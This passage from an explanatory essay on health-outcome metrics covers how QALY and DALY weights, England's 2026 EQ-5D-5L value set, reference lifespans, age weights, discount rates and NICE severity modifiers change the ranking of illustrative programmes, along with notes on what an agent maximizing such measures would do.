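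The same reversal occurs in real data. Manski and Mullahy reanalysed the survey behind the UK's new value set, in which 1,200 people each valued ten states. One state combined severe pain and severe anxiety or depression with slight problems in self-care and usual activities, and no trouble walking. Another combined being unable to walk, wash or dress with moderate problems in everything else. The first state had the higher mean value, at 0.244 against 0.228, but the second had the higher median, at 0.45–0.55 against 0.35–0.45. At the 0.25 quantile the first was higher again, at 0.1–0.2 against 0 or below. (The medians and quantiles are ranges because interviewers offer healthy years in steps.) Each state had fewer than 90 valuations and the means are only 0.016 apart, so the comparison is poor evidence about which state the British public considers worse. It does show that the ranking of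 two states can depend on the rule used to summarise actual survey answers.

A drawback of quantiles is that, unlike the mean, they can stay the same when one person's value changes. Person 1's value for X could fall to −5 without changing the median, however strong the reason for the drop. Two policies can also have the same median even when one is better for some people and worse for none. Manski and Mullahy would break such ties by comparing a second quantile, then a third.

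The proposal applies to the distribution of QALYs across the whole population, which depends on how people's health varies as well as how their preferences vary. Means can be taken in stages, first over preferences for each state and then over patients, but quantiles such as the median cannot. So a designer who put medians into a value set and still added up QALYs would not be maximizing median welfare.

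### How the DALY's weights changed

The DALY's developers have changed both the question they use to set disability weights and the people who answer it. For the first version, in 1993, a panel of public health experts assigned weights to six classes of disability, defined by limits on everyday activities. For the 1996 revision, ten medical experts valued 483 health states. The revision's reputation for rigour and most of the controversy about it came from its use of person trade-offs, but Haagsma and colleagues report that the panel used them for fewer than 1% of the states and placed the others on a rating scale.

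The experts answered two forms of the person trade-off. In the first, they compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who had a disability. In the second, they compared extending healthy people's lives with curing people of the disability. They then had to make their two answers consistent. Blindness had a weight of 0.6 in the older system. For a panel member to reach that figure by both routes, a year of life for 1,000 healthy people had to be worth

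- a year of life for 2,500 blind people, because 1 − 1,000/2,500 = 0.6
- a year's cure for 1,667 blind people, because 1,000/1,667 = 0.6

Someone who thinks blind people's lives are equally worth saving would answer 1,000 to the first question. That answer implies a weight of 0, so curing blindness would count as doing no good. Arnesen and Nord objected in *The value of DALY life* (1999) that the consistency rule in effect forced people to give answers that violated their ethical beliefs and devalued the lives of disabled people.

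Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and her Dutch colleagues, who had run a training workshop in the method, replied in a letter. They agreed that the two questions were different and need not produce the same value, but denied that a disability weight makes disabled people's years worth less. They argued that it describes how severe a condition is, and that without it, preventing or curing disability would show no benefit. Both sides have a point, because the Dutch team was defending the weight as a measure of what a cure achieves, while Arnesen and Nord were attacking its use for deciding whose life to extend.

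The two sides also disagreed about a survey Arnesen and Nord had done of 11 other workshop participants. The Dutch team, which had organized the workshop, complained of being left out. Arnesen and Nord replied that the organizers could hardly say how it felt to be a participant. A survey this small proves little, but the objection to the consistency rule is arithmetical and doesn't depend on it. By 1999 Murray and his colleagues had proposed a new approach.

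For the 2010 edition, Salomon and colleagues surveyed the public instead of a panel and used paired comparisons instead of the person trade-off. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through a website. Respondents read short descriptions in everyday language. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Later revisions use the answers of more than 60,000 people, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*.

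Paired comparisons cannot place a condition on the scale between full health and death, so in one version of the web survey the team asked respondents to compare the health benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent disease. If preventing 5,000 cases of a condition did as much for the population's health as preventing 1,000 deaths, the condition's weight would be 0.2. Salomon and colleagues did not ask the household samples these questions, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot say whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between death and disability. The position of every weight relative to death depends on answers from volunteers in the web survey, where 93% of respondents had higher education and 44% lived in the United States.

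Researchers can anchor the scale in more than one way. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* repeated the exercise in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and tested a second anchoring method alongside the 2010 one.

Many mild conditions received much lower weights in 2010 than before, while some others rose steeply. Salomon and colleagues compared their results with the weights that the World Health Organization had used in its 2004 update:

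| Condition | 2004 update | 2010 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The weight for blindness fell by two thirds, and even the upper end of its uncertainty range, 0.272, is less than half the old figure. Salomon and colleagues suggest that the weight fell partly because respondents were asked a narrower question, about who is healthier. They find it hard to explain the change by the wording of the description, and call for more research into such large differences. The respondents, the question, the descriptions and the statistical method all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

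Wording probably did affect some other weights. The description of profound hearing loss left out anxiety and depression, which may be why its weight was surprisingly low, at 0.03. The descriptions of drug dependence named the drug use as the cause, contrary to the team's usual practice, and moral disapproval may have raised those weights.

An agent that minimizes DALYs would use the new weights as given. Suppose a fourth programme could restore the sight of 250 blind people for five years. With the old weight, it would avert 250 × 5 × 0.60 = 750 DALYs, the same number as programme A. With the new weight, it would avert 244, about half as many as programme B. The 2010 weight for severe visual impairment is 0.191, almost the same as for blindness, so an operation that improved people's sight from blindness to severe impairment would avert almost no DALYs.

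## What happened when England replaced its quality-of-life weights in 2026

On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would replace the value set behind its QALYs, which came from interviews in 1993, with one from interviews in 2023. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reported the decision for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry. By then, economists at the University of Sheffield had recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new weights. The medicines, trial results and prices stayed the same, so the recalculation is close to an experiment in which only the weights change. Under the new weights, cancer medicines were better value than before, and medicines that improve people's lives without lengthening them were much worse value.

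### How the two sets differ

Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, describe the time trade-off survey that Manski and Mullahy reanalysed. Interviewers spoke to 1,200 people from all four nations of the UK between January and September 2023, mostly by video call. The five-level questionnaire can describe 3,125 health states, but the interviews covered 102, so a statistical model estimates the weights for the rest. The researchers dropped any answer that a participant wanted to reconsider. They acknowledge that their Tobit model can't account for every feature of the answers at once.

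The 2026 replacement was England's second attempt. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, had produced a five-level set of weights from 996 interviews. Only 5.1% of health states in that set were valued as worse than dead, compared with over a third in the 1990s set. A government-funded research unit then criticized the data and the modelling. NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* records that the researchers rejected the criticisms and published a defence. NICE kept the old weights and asked for a new study with stricter checks, and an independent team checked the new data at five points.

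The two ends of the scale have changed little. Full health is still 1, and the worst state is now −0.567, compared with −0.594 before. The weights in between are generally higher, and the average across all possible states has risen from 0.137 to 0.322. The relative importance of the five questions has also changed. According to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the research organisation the Office of Health Economics, anxiety or depression and usual activities now matter more, mobility and self-care matter less, and pain or discomfort still matters most.

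Some of the old set's low weights came from one term in its formula. If a patient had "extreme problems" on any of the five questions, the formula subtracted an extra 0.269 on top of the deduction for each answer. This term applied to 211 of the 243 states in the three-level questionnaire. If a treatment changed a patient's only "extreme" answer to "some problems", the weight rose by 0.269 plus the difference between the deductions for the two answers.

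### Recalculating 39 decisions

Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, replaced every quality weight in the economic models from 37 appraisals that NICE published between 2016 and 2024, and changed nothing else. Because the original weights used the three-level questionnaire, they predicted how the same patients would have answered the five-level one, using a survey in which 50,000 people had completed both. The result therefore combines the effects of new preferences and a new questionnaire.

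Nearly all the weights rose, and the lowest ones rose most. NICE's evidence review gives the median changes for each group of medicines:

| Medicines | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extending life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, not extending life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

All 17 cancer medicines became better value, and all 11 decisions in the last group became worse value. In the middle group, seven decisions became better value and four became worse. A 37% fall in QALYs raises the cost per QALY by about 59%, because QALYs are the denominator (1 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.59).

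An invented example shows why higher weights can help one medicine and hurt another. Suppose the old set gives patients a weight of 0.50 without treatment and 0.70 with it. The new set raises these to 0.64 and 0.77, so the lower weight rises more. One medicine gives patients ten years at the treated weight instead of the untreated one. Another keeps patients alive for two extra years at the treated weight. Each costs an extra £40,000.

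| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten better years | 10 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 2.0 QALYs | 10 × (0.77 − 0.64) = 1.3 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY | £20,000 | £30,800 |
| Two extra years | 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 QALYs | 2 × 0.77 = 1.54 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY | £28,600 | £26,000 |

The new weights change the better buy from the first medicine to the second. Both sets of weights assign 0 to being dead and 1 to full health, so when the weights of living patients rise, keeping them alive gains more and there is less room to improve their health.

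The direction of these effects is much better established than their size. The earlier English set, which used different respondents and a different model, also favoured longer life over better life. But the 59% comes from only 11 estimates, and the economists chose the appraisals to cover each type of medicine, not to form a representative sample. NICE warns against applying the figure to all treatments that improve quality of life, because the effect depends on the size of the benefit and which of the five questions it shows up in. The 11 decisions concerned conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, psoriasis and hair loss, but no mental illnesses. OHE expects that treatments for mental illness may well benefit from the new weights.

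Patients in the very worst states may also be an exception. Mumford, Candlish and colleagues compared the new weights for all 3,125 states with the ones NICE's previous method would have produced, in *Transition-level utility implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. The new weight was higher for 79.4% of the states but 0.041 lower for the worst state. A treatment that brought someone out of that state could therefore gain more QALYs than before.

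### What NICE conceded, and why it went ahead

About a fifth of NICE's recent appraisals concern non-cancer medicines that do not extend life. Many of the patients count as disabled under British law. In its equality assessment, *Modular update* (2026), NICE accepts that the change "could lead to indirect discrimination", meaning that a rule that applies to everyone may still disadvantage some disabled people. It names people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those who might lose. Cancer also counts as a disability in law, so some disabled people stand to gain.

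NICE considers the risk justified because the new set is an "evidence-based improvement" that it will apply equally to every condition. It also promises to brief its committees on who might lose and to remind them of the flexibility they already have, such as accepting a different questionnaire if there is evidence that EQ-5D works badly for a condition.

That safeguard has worked inconsistently. *A new value set, an old question* (2026) examined appraisals that had used other measures and found nine explicit arguments that EQ-5D was inappropriate. Seven were that it was insensitive or gave implausible results. Committees accepted some claims of insensitivity, rejected some and deferred others, and the supporting evidence rarely met NICE's requirements. Such challenges were concentrated in conditions other than cancer, where the new weights do the most harm. NICE's extra weight for severe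 conditions is also unlikely to offset the loss, because the switch changed that weight in only two of a larger sample of 57 decisions and lowered it both times.

NICE nevertheless expects little loss of access to these medicines, because small price cuts could offset the change. Most of the medicines in the last group provide very few extra QALYs, so a small change in cost has a large effect on the cost per QALY. Suppose a new medicine costs £10,000 and replaces one that costs £9,000. If its QALY gain falls by 37%, the extra cost must also fall by 37% to restore the old ratio. That is £370, or less than 4% of the medicine's price. A medicine that replaces nothing would need a price cut of the full 37%. NICE bases its expectation on confidential commercial data, so outsiders cannot check how many medicines resemble the first case. It also assumes that companies will agree to the cuts.

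The industry is less confident. Lamb reports that the association checked 71 appraisals itself and found the same pattern, including that patients might lose access to some medicines or face new restrictions on them. The association wants NICE to monitor the effects closely and add safeguards if patients lose out. Drug companies have an interest in higher QALY gains, though many also sell the cancer medicines that benefit from the new weights.

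NICE will not reopen past decisions just because the weights have changed. A migraine drug it approved under the old weights stays approved, while an equally good rival at the same price may now look too expensive.

### What "more accurate" can mean for a set of preferences

NICE's defence depends on the word "accurate". In *Better data for better decisions*, Sophie Cooper, one of NICE's senior scientific advisers, writes that the new set will allow more accurate assessments and help direct money to the treatments that make the biggest difference to people's lives. Researchers have no independent measurement to check a value set against, so the claim cannot mean that the new weights are closer to a known true value.

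NICE is almost certainly right if it means that the new set better records what British adults say when interviewers ask them these questions. A sample from 2023 represents today's population better than one from 1993, and the independent checks were thorough.

The new set is also more consistent than the method it replaces. Many trials already used the five-level questionnaire, and NICE had analysts convert the answers to the old three-level weights. Mumford and colleagues looked at 12,500 changes in which a patient gets one level worse on one question. With the conversion, the weight went up in 11.4% of them, which is a fault whatever someone thinks about the value of health. With the new set, it never went up.

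Neither of these improvements shows that the new balance between longer life and better life is right, and that balance decides who gains and who loses. NICE's question-and-answer page, *The EQ-5D-5L*, attributes the shift to people now being less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but also to the new questionnaire and better methods of interviewing and modelling. Nobody has separated these causes. The British public may care more about staying alive than it did in 1993, or the old interviews and formula may have made illness look worse than people thought it was. Patients with migraine or psoriasis may therefore be losing because other people changed their minds, or they may be losing an advantage they should never have had.

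A value set can also measure preferences accurately but be based on the wrong question. In time trade-offs, respondents make choices about their own lives. OHE points out that when researchers instead ask how the health service should treat patients at the end of life, many people would rather improve those patients' quality of life than extend their lives. That preference is the opposite of the one reflected in the new weights. OHE sees no contradiction, since a person can want more time for themselves and still think that a public service should put comfort first. But NICE spends public money, so it is hard to see why people's preferences for their own lives should alone settle the matter.

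The new survey's claimed accuracy is therefore a good reason to prefer it to the old one, but it does little to justify the losses among disabled patients. Justifying those losses requires a separate argument, such as that the public's present willingness to trade years of life for better health should decide what the health service buys.

### What the new weights do to programme C

Programme C resembles the medicines that lost the most, because it improves health without saving lives. A 37% fall reduces its gain from 0.16 to about 0.10 per person.

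| Programme | QALYs, old weights | QALYs, new weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | 750 |
| B | 480 | 480 |
| C | 1,000 × 5 × 0.16 = 800 | 1,000 × 5 × 0.10 = 500 |

A now wins easily, and C is barely ahead of B. A and B keep the same scores only because everyone they save lives in full health, which has a weight of 1 in both sets. If the survivors had ordinary ailments, the new weights would probably raise both scores and put C further behind A.

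The figure of 500 is rough because it applies the median for a few medicines to an invented programme. The change of winner depends less on that figure, since any fall of more than about 6% in C's gain would put A first. But if C treated depression, its gain might not fall at all.

An agent set to maximize QALYs would move the money from C to A as soon as someone replaced the table of weights, although nothing had changed for C's 1,000 participants. A partial replacement could be worse, because many published studies still report the old weights and an agent that collects figures from the literature may combine the two sets. In the example of the two medicines, taking the untreated patients' weight from an old study (0.50) and the treated patients' weight from a new one (0.77) gives a gain of 0.27 a year, which is larger than the gain under either set. NICE's proposed rules require analysts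 to convert all the weights in a model to the new set, and an agent would need the same rule.

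## Setting the length of a full life and the weight of future years

England's new quality weights left the scores of programmes A and B unchanged, but those scores also depend on three assumptions: that a full life lasts 80 years, that a year of childhood counts as much as a year of adulthood, and that a year of life in 2080 counts as much as one in 2027. Murray and his collaborators rejected the last two assumptions when they designed the DALY but later accepted them.

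### How long a full life should last

If the reference lifespan rose from 80 to 90, every death that A or B prevents would count for ten more years. A would score 850, B 720 and C still 800, so A would take first place from C. The lead changes at 85, which is well within the range that people use. A worked example in Giving What We Can's *What values do we need to keep in mind about the DALY?* (2015), a blog post from an organisation that promotes effective giving, sets the standard at 87.8 years. (Real tables also give a 60-year-old a higher expected age at death than a newborn, since the 60-year-old has already survived the earlier years. That helps B a little.)

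Murray's single table for the whole world keeps a death in Kigali from counting for less than a death in Paris. It suits a study of how much health the world has lost, but an agent deciding where to spend money needs to know how many years the money will add. Suppose A operates where five-year-olds usually live to 50, and B where 60-year-olds usually live to 80. A's ten children would gain 450 years in total, fewer than B's 480. With a standard of 80, A is credited with 750 years, including 300 that the children will live only if other risks to their lives fall.

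However, an agent that used the local figures would steadily move money away from places where people die young, which is the kind of unfairness Murray wanted to avoid. A designer who shares that concern could forecast years of life realistically and give such places extra priority through a separate, visible weight.

Apart from people's health, Murray let only their age and sex affect the count. Early editions gave women a reference lifespan 2.5 years longer than men's at birth, to reflect what Murray called a biological difference in survival potential. If the same gap applied at age 5, saving ten girls of that age would avert 25 more DALYs than saving ten boys. The 2010 edition gave both sexes the same lifespan. Murray and his colleagues noted that the observed gap was narrowing, and they also saw no reason for society to have "lower aspirations for health for males than females". Schroeder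 points out that if 2.5 years was Murray's best estimate of the biological difference, the switch to equal lifespans introduced a value judgment where there had been none.

A reference lifespan also needs a starting point. The standard DALY starts at birth, so it counts about 80 lost years for a baby who dies an hour after birth and none for a baby who dies an hour before. A maternity programme would score 800, as much as C, for preventing ten deaths just after birth, but 0 for preventing ten stillbirths. Schroeder mentions a 2006 proposal by Jamison and colleagues to include deaths before birth and treat them as continuous with deaths in early infancy.

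A metric can remove the jump at birth in more than one way. If a stillbirth counts for the full 80 years, it is a greater loss than the death of a five-year-old, which counts for 75. If the loss builds up gradually through pregnancy and infancy, saving a newborn counts for less than it does now. Medical data can't settle which is right. Leaving stillbirths out is also a value judgment, and an agent that adopted it would count no benefit from better care during labour except where that care also protected mothers or live-born babies.

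### Whether some ages should count for more

In the original DALY, Murray gave each year of life a weight that depended on the person's age:

weight at age x = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The weight is 0 at birth, peaks at 1.52 at age 25, and declines to 0.90 at 60 and 0.62 at 75. A year of a 25-year-old's life therefore counts for about two and a half times as much as a year of a 75-year-old's. To score a death, an analyst adds up the weights of all the years the person would have lived. Only the first moment of life has a weight of 0, and the weights from birth to 80 add up to about 86 years, so Giving What We Can is mistaken in concluding from the formula that a newborn's death counted for nothing.

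The ages of C's participants have made no difference until now. With age weights they matter a great deal:

| Programme | Without age weights | With age weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | 841 |
| B | 480 | 341 |
| C, if participants are 25 at the start | 800 | 1,213 |
| C, if participants are 70 at the start | 800 | 529 |

Murray defended the weighting by arguing that children and old people depend on young adults for care, money and emotional support, so illness among young adults does more harm to everyone else. He did not claim that a young adult's life is worth more in itself. Writing with Acharya in 1997, he called the well-being of some age groups "instrumental in making society flourish".

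This defence would also justify extra weights that its proponents did not want. Giving What We Can observes that people also depend on doctors and nurses, so the same reasoning would give these workers extra weight, and perhaps people with higher incomes too. A defender can reply that age is different, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age and gets the high weights in turn. That reply has some force, but it rests on fairness over a lifetime, so it would justify some set of age weights without showing that they should follow people's usefulness to others.

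The economists Anand and Hanson raised a more practical objection in 1997. Once analysts had calculated a disease burden with age weights and discounting, nobody could remove them without returning to the original data. Schroeder gives the example of the 1990 study, which attributed 28 million years of life lost to malaria. These were weighted years, and a reader who disagreed with the weights could not work out the actual number from the total. Publishing the results both ways would answer this objection, so it is an argument against hiding age weights more than against using them. It matters particularly for an agent that gathers published totals, since the agent could not undo the weights either.

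### What discounting does to the example

At a yearly discount rate r, a year of life that begins t years from now counts as roughly e^(−rt) of a year today. Adding up the whole of a remaining life of L years gives

discounted years = (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

However long the life, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/r, or 33.3 years at a rate of 3%. At that rate, the 75 years ahead of a child saved by A count as 29.8, and the 20 years ahead of a 60-year-old saved by B count as 15.0. Saving the child is then worth about twice as much as saving the 60-year-old, down from 3.75 times as much without discounting. Because B saves 2.4 people for every child A saves, discounting at 3% gives B the higher total instead of A.

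| Yearly rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 750 | 480 | 800 |
| 1.5% | 450 | 415 | 771 |
| 3% | 298 | 361 | 743 |
| 3.5% | 265 | 345 | 734 |

A and B tie at a discount rate of about 1.9%. C stays ahead throughout because its benefits all arrive within five years. England's new quality weights cut C's undiscounted score to about 500 and put A first, but discounting at any rate above about 1.3% would put C back in the lead.

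### The arguments for discounting health

The usual case for discounting has several parts, and they do not all apply to health. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance from Britain's finance ministry that predates this year's change, builds up a standard rate of 3.5% as follows:

0.5% (impatience) + 1% (catastrophic risk) + 1 × 2% (growth) = 3.5%

The growth term assumes that people will be 2% richer each year and that an extra pound matters less to a richer person. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way when incomes rise. The Treasury's guidance therefore leaves growth out for health, which gives a rate of 1.5%. Whether A or B ranks higher depends on whether growth is left out.

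Evidence of impatience is harder to interpret for health than for money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, Matthew Taylor argues that people generally want good experiences sooner. His colleague Hayden Holmes replies that people can't save or trade health as they can money, and that many would accept slightly worse health today in return for better health in old age. Those people would have a negative discount rate for health.

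The risk term rests on a prediction that a disaster may prevent the benefits from arriving. A designer who includes it has to avoid counting the same danger twice. If the forecast of how long A's children will live already allows for the chance of early death, adding that chance to the discount rate lowers the value of their years for the same risk again.

Another argument is that health and money should be discounted at the same rate, because otherwise waiting always looks better. Suppose an agent has £1 million and can buy a year of healthy life for £10,000. It can buy 100 years of life now or, if it invests the money at 3%, 134 in ten years' time and 181 in twenty. An agent that didn't discount health would keep waiting and never help anyone. If it discounted health at 3% too, the total would be worth 100 years today whenever it spent the money, so it would have no reason to wait.

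The paradox depends on the price staying at £10,000 and on the agent being free to save its money. The agent in the running example has to fund a programme now, so the paradox gives it no reason to discount the later years of the people it saves. If an agent can save its money, a deadline for spending it would also prevent endless postponement. Schroeder adds that someone who discounts to avoid endless postponement may still be making a value judgment, since they assume that postponing forever would be wrong.

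A related argument for discounting is that vaccine research could prevent infections forever, so without discounting its benefit would be infinite and it would deserve the whole budget. Giving What We Can reports Toby Ord and Robert Wiblin's reply that somebody else would probably have developed the vaccine eventually, so the research should get credit only for the years by which it brings the vaccine forward. Counting only those years makes the benefit finite without reducing the value placed on future people's health.

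Fairness between generations can be an argument for or against discounting. Murray discounted in the early DALY mainly because he feared that people alive now might otherwise have to sacrifice too much for later generations. But at a 3% discount rate, a death in 50 years counts for about 0.22 of a death today, and Giving What We Can asks whether it is fair to treat five such deaths as roughly equal to one now. HM Treasury cites the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which found it indefensible to apply pure impatience to decisions that irreversibly take wealth from future people. The Treasury's guidance therefore required analysts to repeat the calculation without pure impatience for any project lasting more than 50 years.

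Programme A lasts that long, but it does not trade off one generation's interests against another's, because the years of life it adds in 2080 go to children who are alive today. Discounting those years makes the children's old age count for less than their childhood.

### Britain's new discount rate

In June 2026, two economists whom the Treasury had commissioned recommended a lower standard rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, arrived at 3% by changing most of the old components. They cut expected growth to 1.5% and raised the figure for how quickly extra money loses its value from 1 to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5% because the chance of a severe economic disaster makes it more worthwhile to provide for the future:

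0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance, Freeman and Groom settled on 2% and added 1% for risk. The old rate also included 1% for risk, but that covered a mixture of dangers, including catastrophe and the chance that a project becomes obsolete. The new 1% is there because most public projects tend to deliver their largest benefits when the country is already doing well. Projects such as pandemic preparedness do the most good when things go badly, so Freeman and Groom would allow a rate of 1.5% for them.

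Reuters reported that the Treasury announced the cut from 3.5% to 3% on 4 September. The Chancellor, John Healey, later confirmed it in the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years.

Freeman and Groom proposed abolishing the separate discount rate for health, converting health into money and discounting the money at the new standard rate of 3%. They also suggested that the monetary value of health could rise by about 2% a year by default, until analysts have estimated how it changes with income. A 3% discount on something whose value grows by 2% a year has about the same effect as a 1% discount. At 1%, A scores 528 and B scores 435, so a designer who copied the 3% into a health objective but left out the growth would fund B instead of A.

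NICE has yet to announce whether it will follow. It discounts both costs and health at 3.5%. Its older guidance based that figure on the Treasury's recommendations for costs, which is a reason to expect a change, but its past decisions give less reason to expect one. NICE's *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021) found evidence for a cut to 1.5%, but NICE kept the higher rate because of the wider consequences for the health service. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* confirms this decision and adds that committees may use 1.5% in some cases. *Determinants of the acceptance of the NICE non-reference case 1.5% discount rate*, a conference abstract from November 2026, found that committees had accepted the lower rate for conditions that begin early in life, when there was strong evidence of lasting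 benefit.

The health economist O'Mahony and a co-author have argued that a lower discount rate may also require a lower limit on the cost per QALY. A lower rate makes the distant benefits of a new medicine look larger, but it also makes the distant benefits of the care that the health service gives up to pay for it look larger. If NICE lowered the rate without lowering the limit, it might approve medicines that displace more health than they produce.

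In the running example, lowering the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% would not change the order of the programmes, but lowering it to 1.5% would put A ahead of B.

### Whether today's DALY only describes

The Global Burden of Disease study dropped both age weights and discounting from its main results in 2010. Murray and his colleagues called the DALY "a strict summary measure of population health", by which they meant that it should measure how much health people lose, and that others should judge how much each loss matters. They also rejected their earlier argument for discounting.

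Schroeder finds the stated reasons for dropping age weights slightly unclear. Counting every year equally is a value judgment if the reason is that health at every age deserves equal concern, but not if the aim is to measure lost health without taking a view on which ages matter more. The stated reasons mention equal concern, but Schroeder thinks the intended aim was probably to measure lost health.

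Even on that reading, the description fits only part of the measure. The 2010 edition still used one reference lifespan instead of the years each victim would otherwise have lived. The paper from that edition that called the DALY a strict summary measure also gave a moral reason for treating men and women equally.

Moving the reference lifespan from 80 to 90 changes which programme comes first. A defender could compare the reference lifespan to sea level in measurements of altitude, since someone has to choose both, and once they are chosen, anyone can check the height of a mountain or how many years before the standard age a person died. The comparison is fair to that extent, but moving sea level doesn't change the order of the mountains.

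Removing a weight can also change a ranking as much as adding one:

| | No age weights | Age weights |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | A 750, B 480 | A 841, B 341 |
| Discounting at 3% | A 298, B 361 | A 364, B 263 |

The original DALY, with both age weights and discounting, ranks A ahead of B, and so does the 2010 version, which has neither. An analyst who removed only the age weights would rank B ahead. Many analysts have been in that position. Schroeder reported in 2017 that most other burden of disease studies still discounted. An agent comparing DALY figures from different studies would need to check which adjustments each one used.

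Some economists think the measure should not try to leave values out. Alan Williams, one of the York economists who sketched an early forerunner of the QALY, argued that ethical principles stay vague, and officials cannot apply them consistently, until someone puts numbers on them. Critics reply that economists have no special expertise in ethics and that weighted figures may confuse the people who use them. Neither side's measure would be a neutral objective for an agent, because if the agent minimizes DALYs, a discount rate of 0% is as much a value judgment as a rate of 3%.

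## Adding up across people and setting a price

Every score so far has been a simple sum. Programme C's 800 QALYs come from 1,000 people gaining 0.8 each, and programme A's 750 come from ten people gaining 75 each. An agent that compares only the totals assumes that it doesn't matter who gains or how the total is divided among people.

### The simple sum

The usual rule adds up people's gains without any weights:

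total benefit = ΔQ₁ + ΔQ₂ + … + ΔQₙ

Here ΔQ is the number of QALYs a programme adds to one person's life. The rule has several attractions. Nobody's year counts for more because they are rich or useful to others. Someone who didn't know which patient they would be, and wanted the most expected healthy life, would choose it. Any other rule can also leave the population with less health. If a health service chooses a treatment that gains eight QALYs over one that gains ten, because the eight go to sicker people, it gives up two QALYs for fairness.

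But the sum doesn't account for how badly off people are. Raising one person's quality weight from 0.2 to 0.4 counts the same as raising another's from 0.7 to 0.9. Summing also lets small gains to many people outweigh a few lives, as in Brock's example of people who need glasses. If a million people could each gain 0.001 QALYs, or about nine hours of healthy life, an agent maximizing the sum would choose that over saving A's ten children. Counting QALYs equally also doesn't mean counting people equally, because an extra year for someone with a lasting disability scores less than 1, which critics call discrimination.

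### NICE's severity weights

Suppose an agent can treat only one of two people, and either would gain 5 QALYs. Ann is 70, has always been healthy, and will die immediately without treatment. Ben is 30 and has been ill since birth. He has had 12 QALYs so far and, without treatment, will live to 60 at a quality weight of 0.5, gaining another 15. The simple sum of QALYs is the same whichever person the agent treats.

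NICE gives extra weight to medicines for severe conditions, and it judges severity by the future health that patients lose under current care. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, sets out the two measures it uses:

absolute shortfall = Qh − Qc

proportional shortfall = (Qh − Qc) / Qh

Qh is the number of QALYs people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect, and Qc is the number patients can expect. Wailoo gives the example of patients aged 20 who will live to 70 at a weight of 0.5, instead of to 80 in full health. Qh is 60 and Qc is 25, so the absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 0.58.

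| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.85 | below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more |

If the two measures point to different weights, NICE uses the higher one. Under NICE's manual, analysts discount future QALYs at 3.5% before calculating either measure. In Wailoo's illustration, this cuts the absolute shortfall from 35, far above the cut-off of 18, to about 13, so the patients get a weight of 1.2. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the shortfall would be about 22 and they would get 1.7. If NICE lowered its discount rate, it would also raise severity weights, unless it moved the cut-offs.

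Discounting makes it hard for older people to qualify through absolute shortfall. If everyone could expect full health until 80, nobody aged 65 or over could lose 12 discounted QALYs, and nobody aged 52 or over could lose 18. Ann qualifies through proportional shortfall instead. She has only ten years to lose, but she would lose them all, so her proportional shortfall is 1 and her weight is 1.7. Ben's absolute shortfall is about 14 and his proportional shortfall is about 0.6, so his weight is 1.2. The agent would treat Ann, because her weighted gain is 8.5 and Ben's is 6. As Wailoo points out, the definition ignores past health, so Ben's 30 years of illness make no difference.

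The cut-offs also create sudden jumps. When a condition's proportional shortfall rises from 0.94 to 0.95, a medicine's weighted benefit rises by more than 40%, though the patients are hardly any worse off.

There is little evidence for these numbers. NICE introduced them in 2022 to replace a rule that had favoured life-extending treatments for people close to death. OHE notes that British surveys had typically found no public support for that preference. It was only in May 2025 that NICE commissioned The Social Agency to explore with members of the public whether and how severity should count. Cost also limited the choice of weights, according to *Government must free NICE to unlock access to medicines for severe conditions*, from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). The ABPI complains that NICE was instructed not to let changes to its methods raise overall costs.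 Its members would gain from higher weights, but if it is right about the instruction, the weights reflect a budget as well as a view of fairness.

For very rare diseases, NICE can apply a different weight that depends on how much each patient gains. The weight rises in equal steps from 1 for a gain of 10 QALYs to 3 for a gain of 30. A treatment that gains 20 QALYs for one patient would then score 40. Under the simple sum, it would score 20, the same as a treatment that gains one QALY for each of 20 patients.

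### Counting health over a whole life

Alan Williams, the York economist, thought that fairness should depend on a person's whole life. On his "fair innings" argument, people who have already had a reasonable share of healthy life have a weaker claim to more than people who will otherwise fall short of it. In general form:

total benefit = Σ v(Hᵢ) × ΔQᵢ

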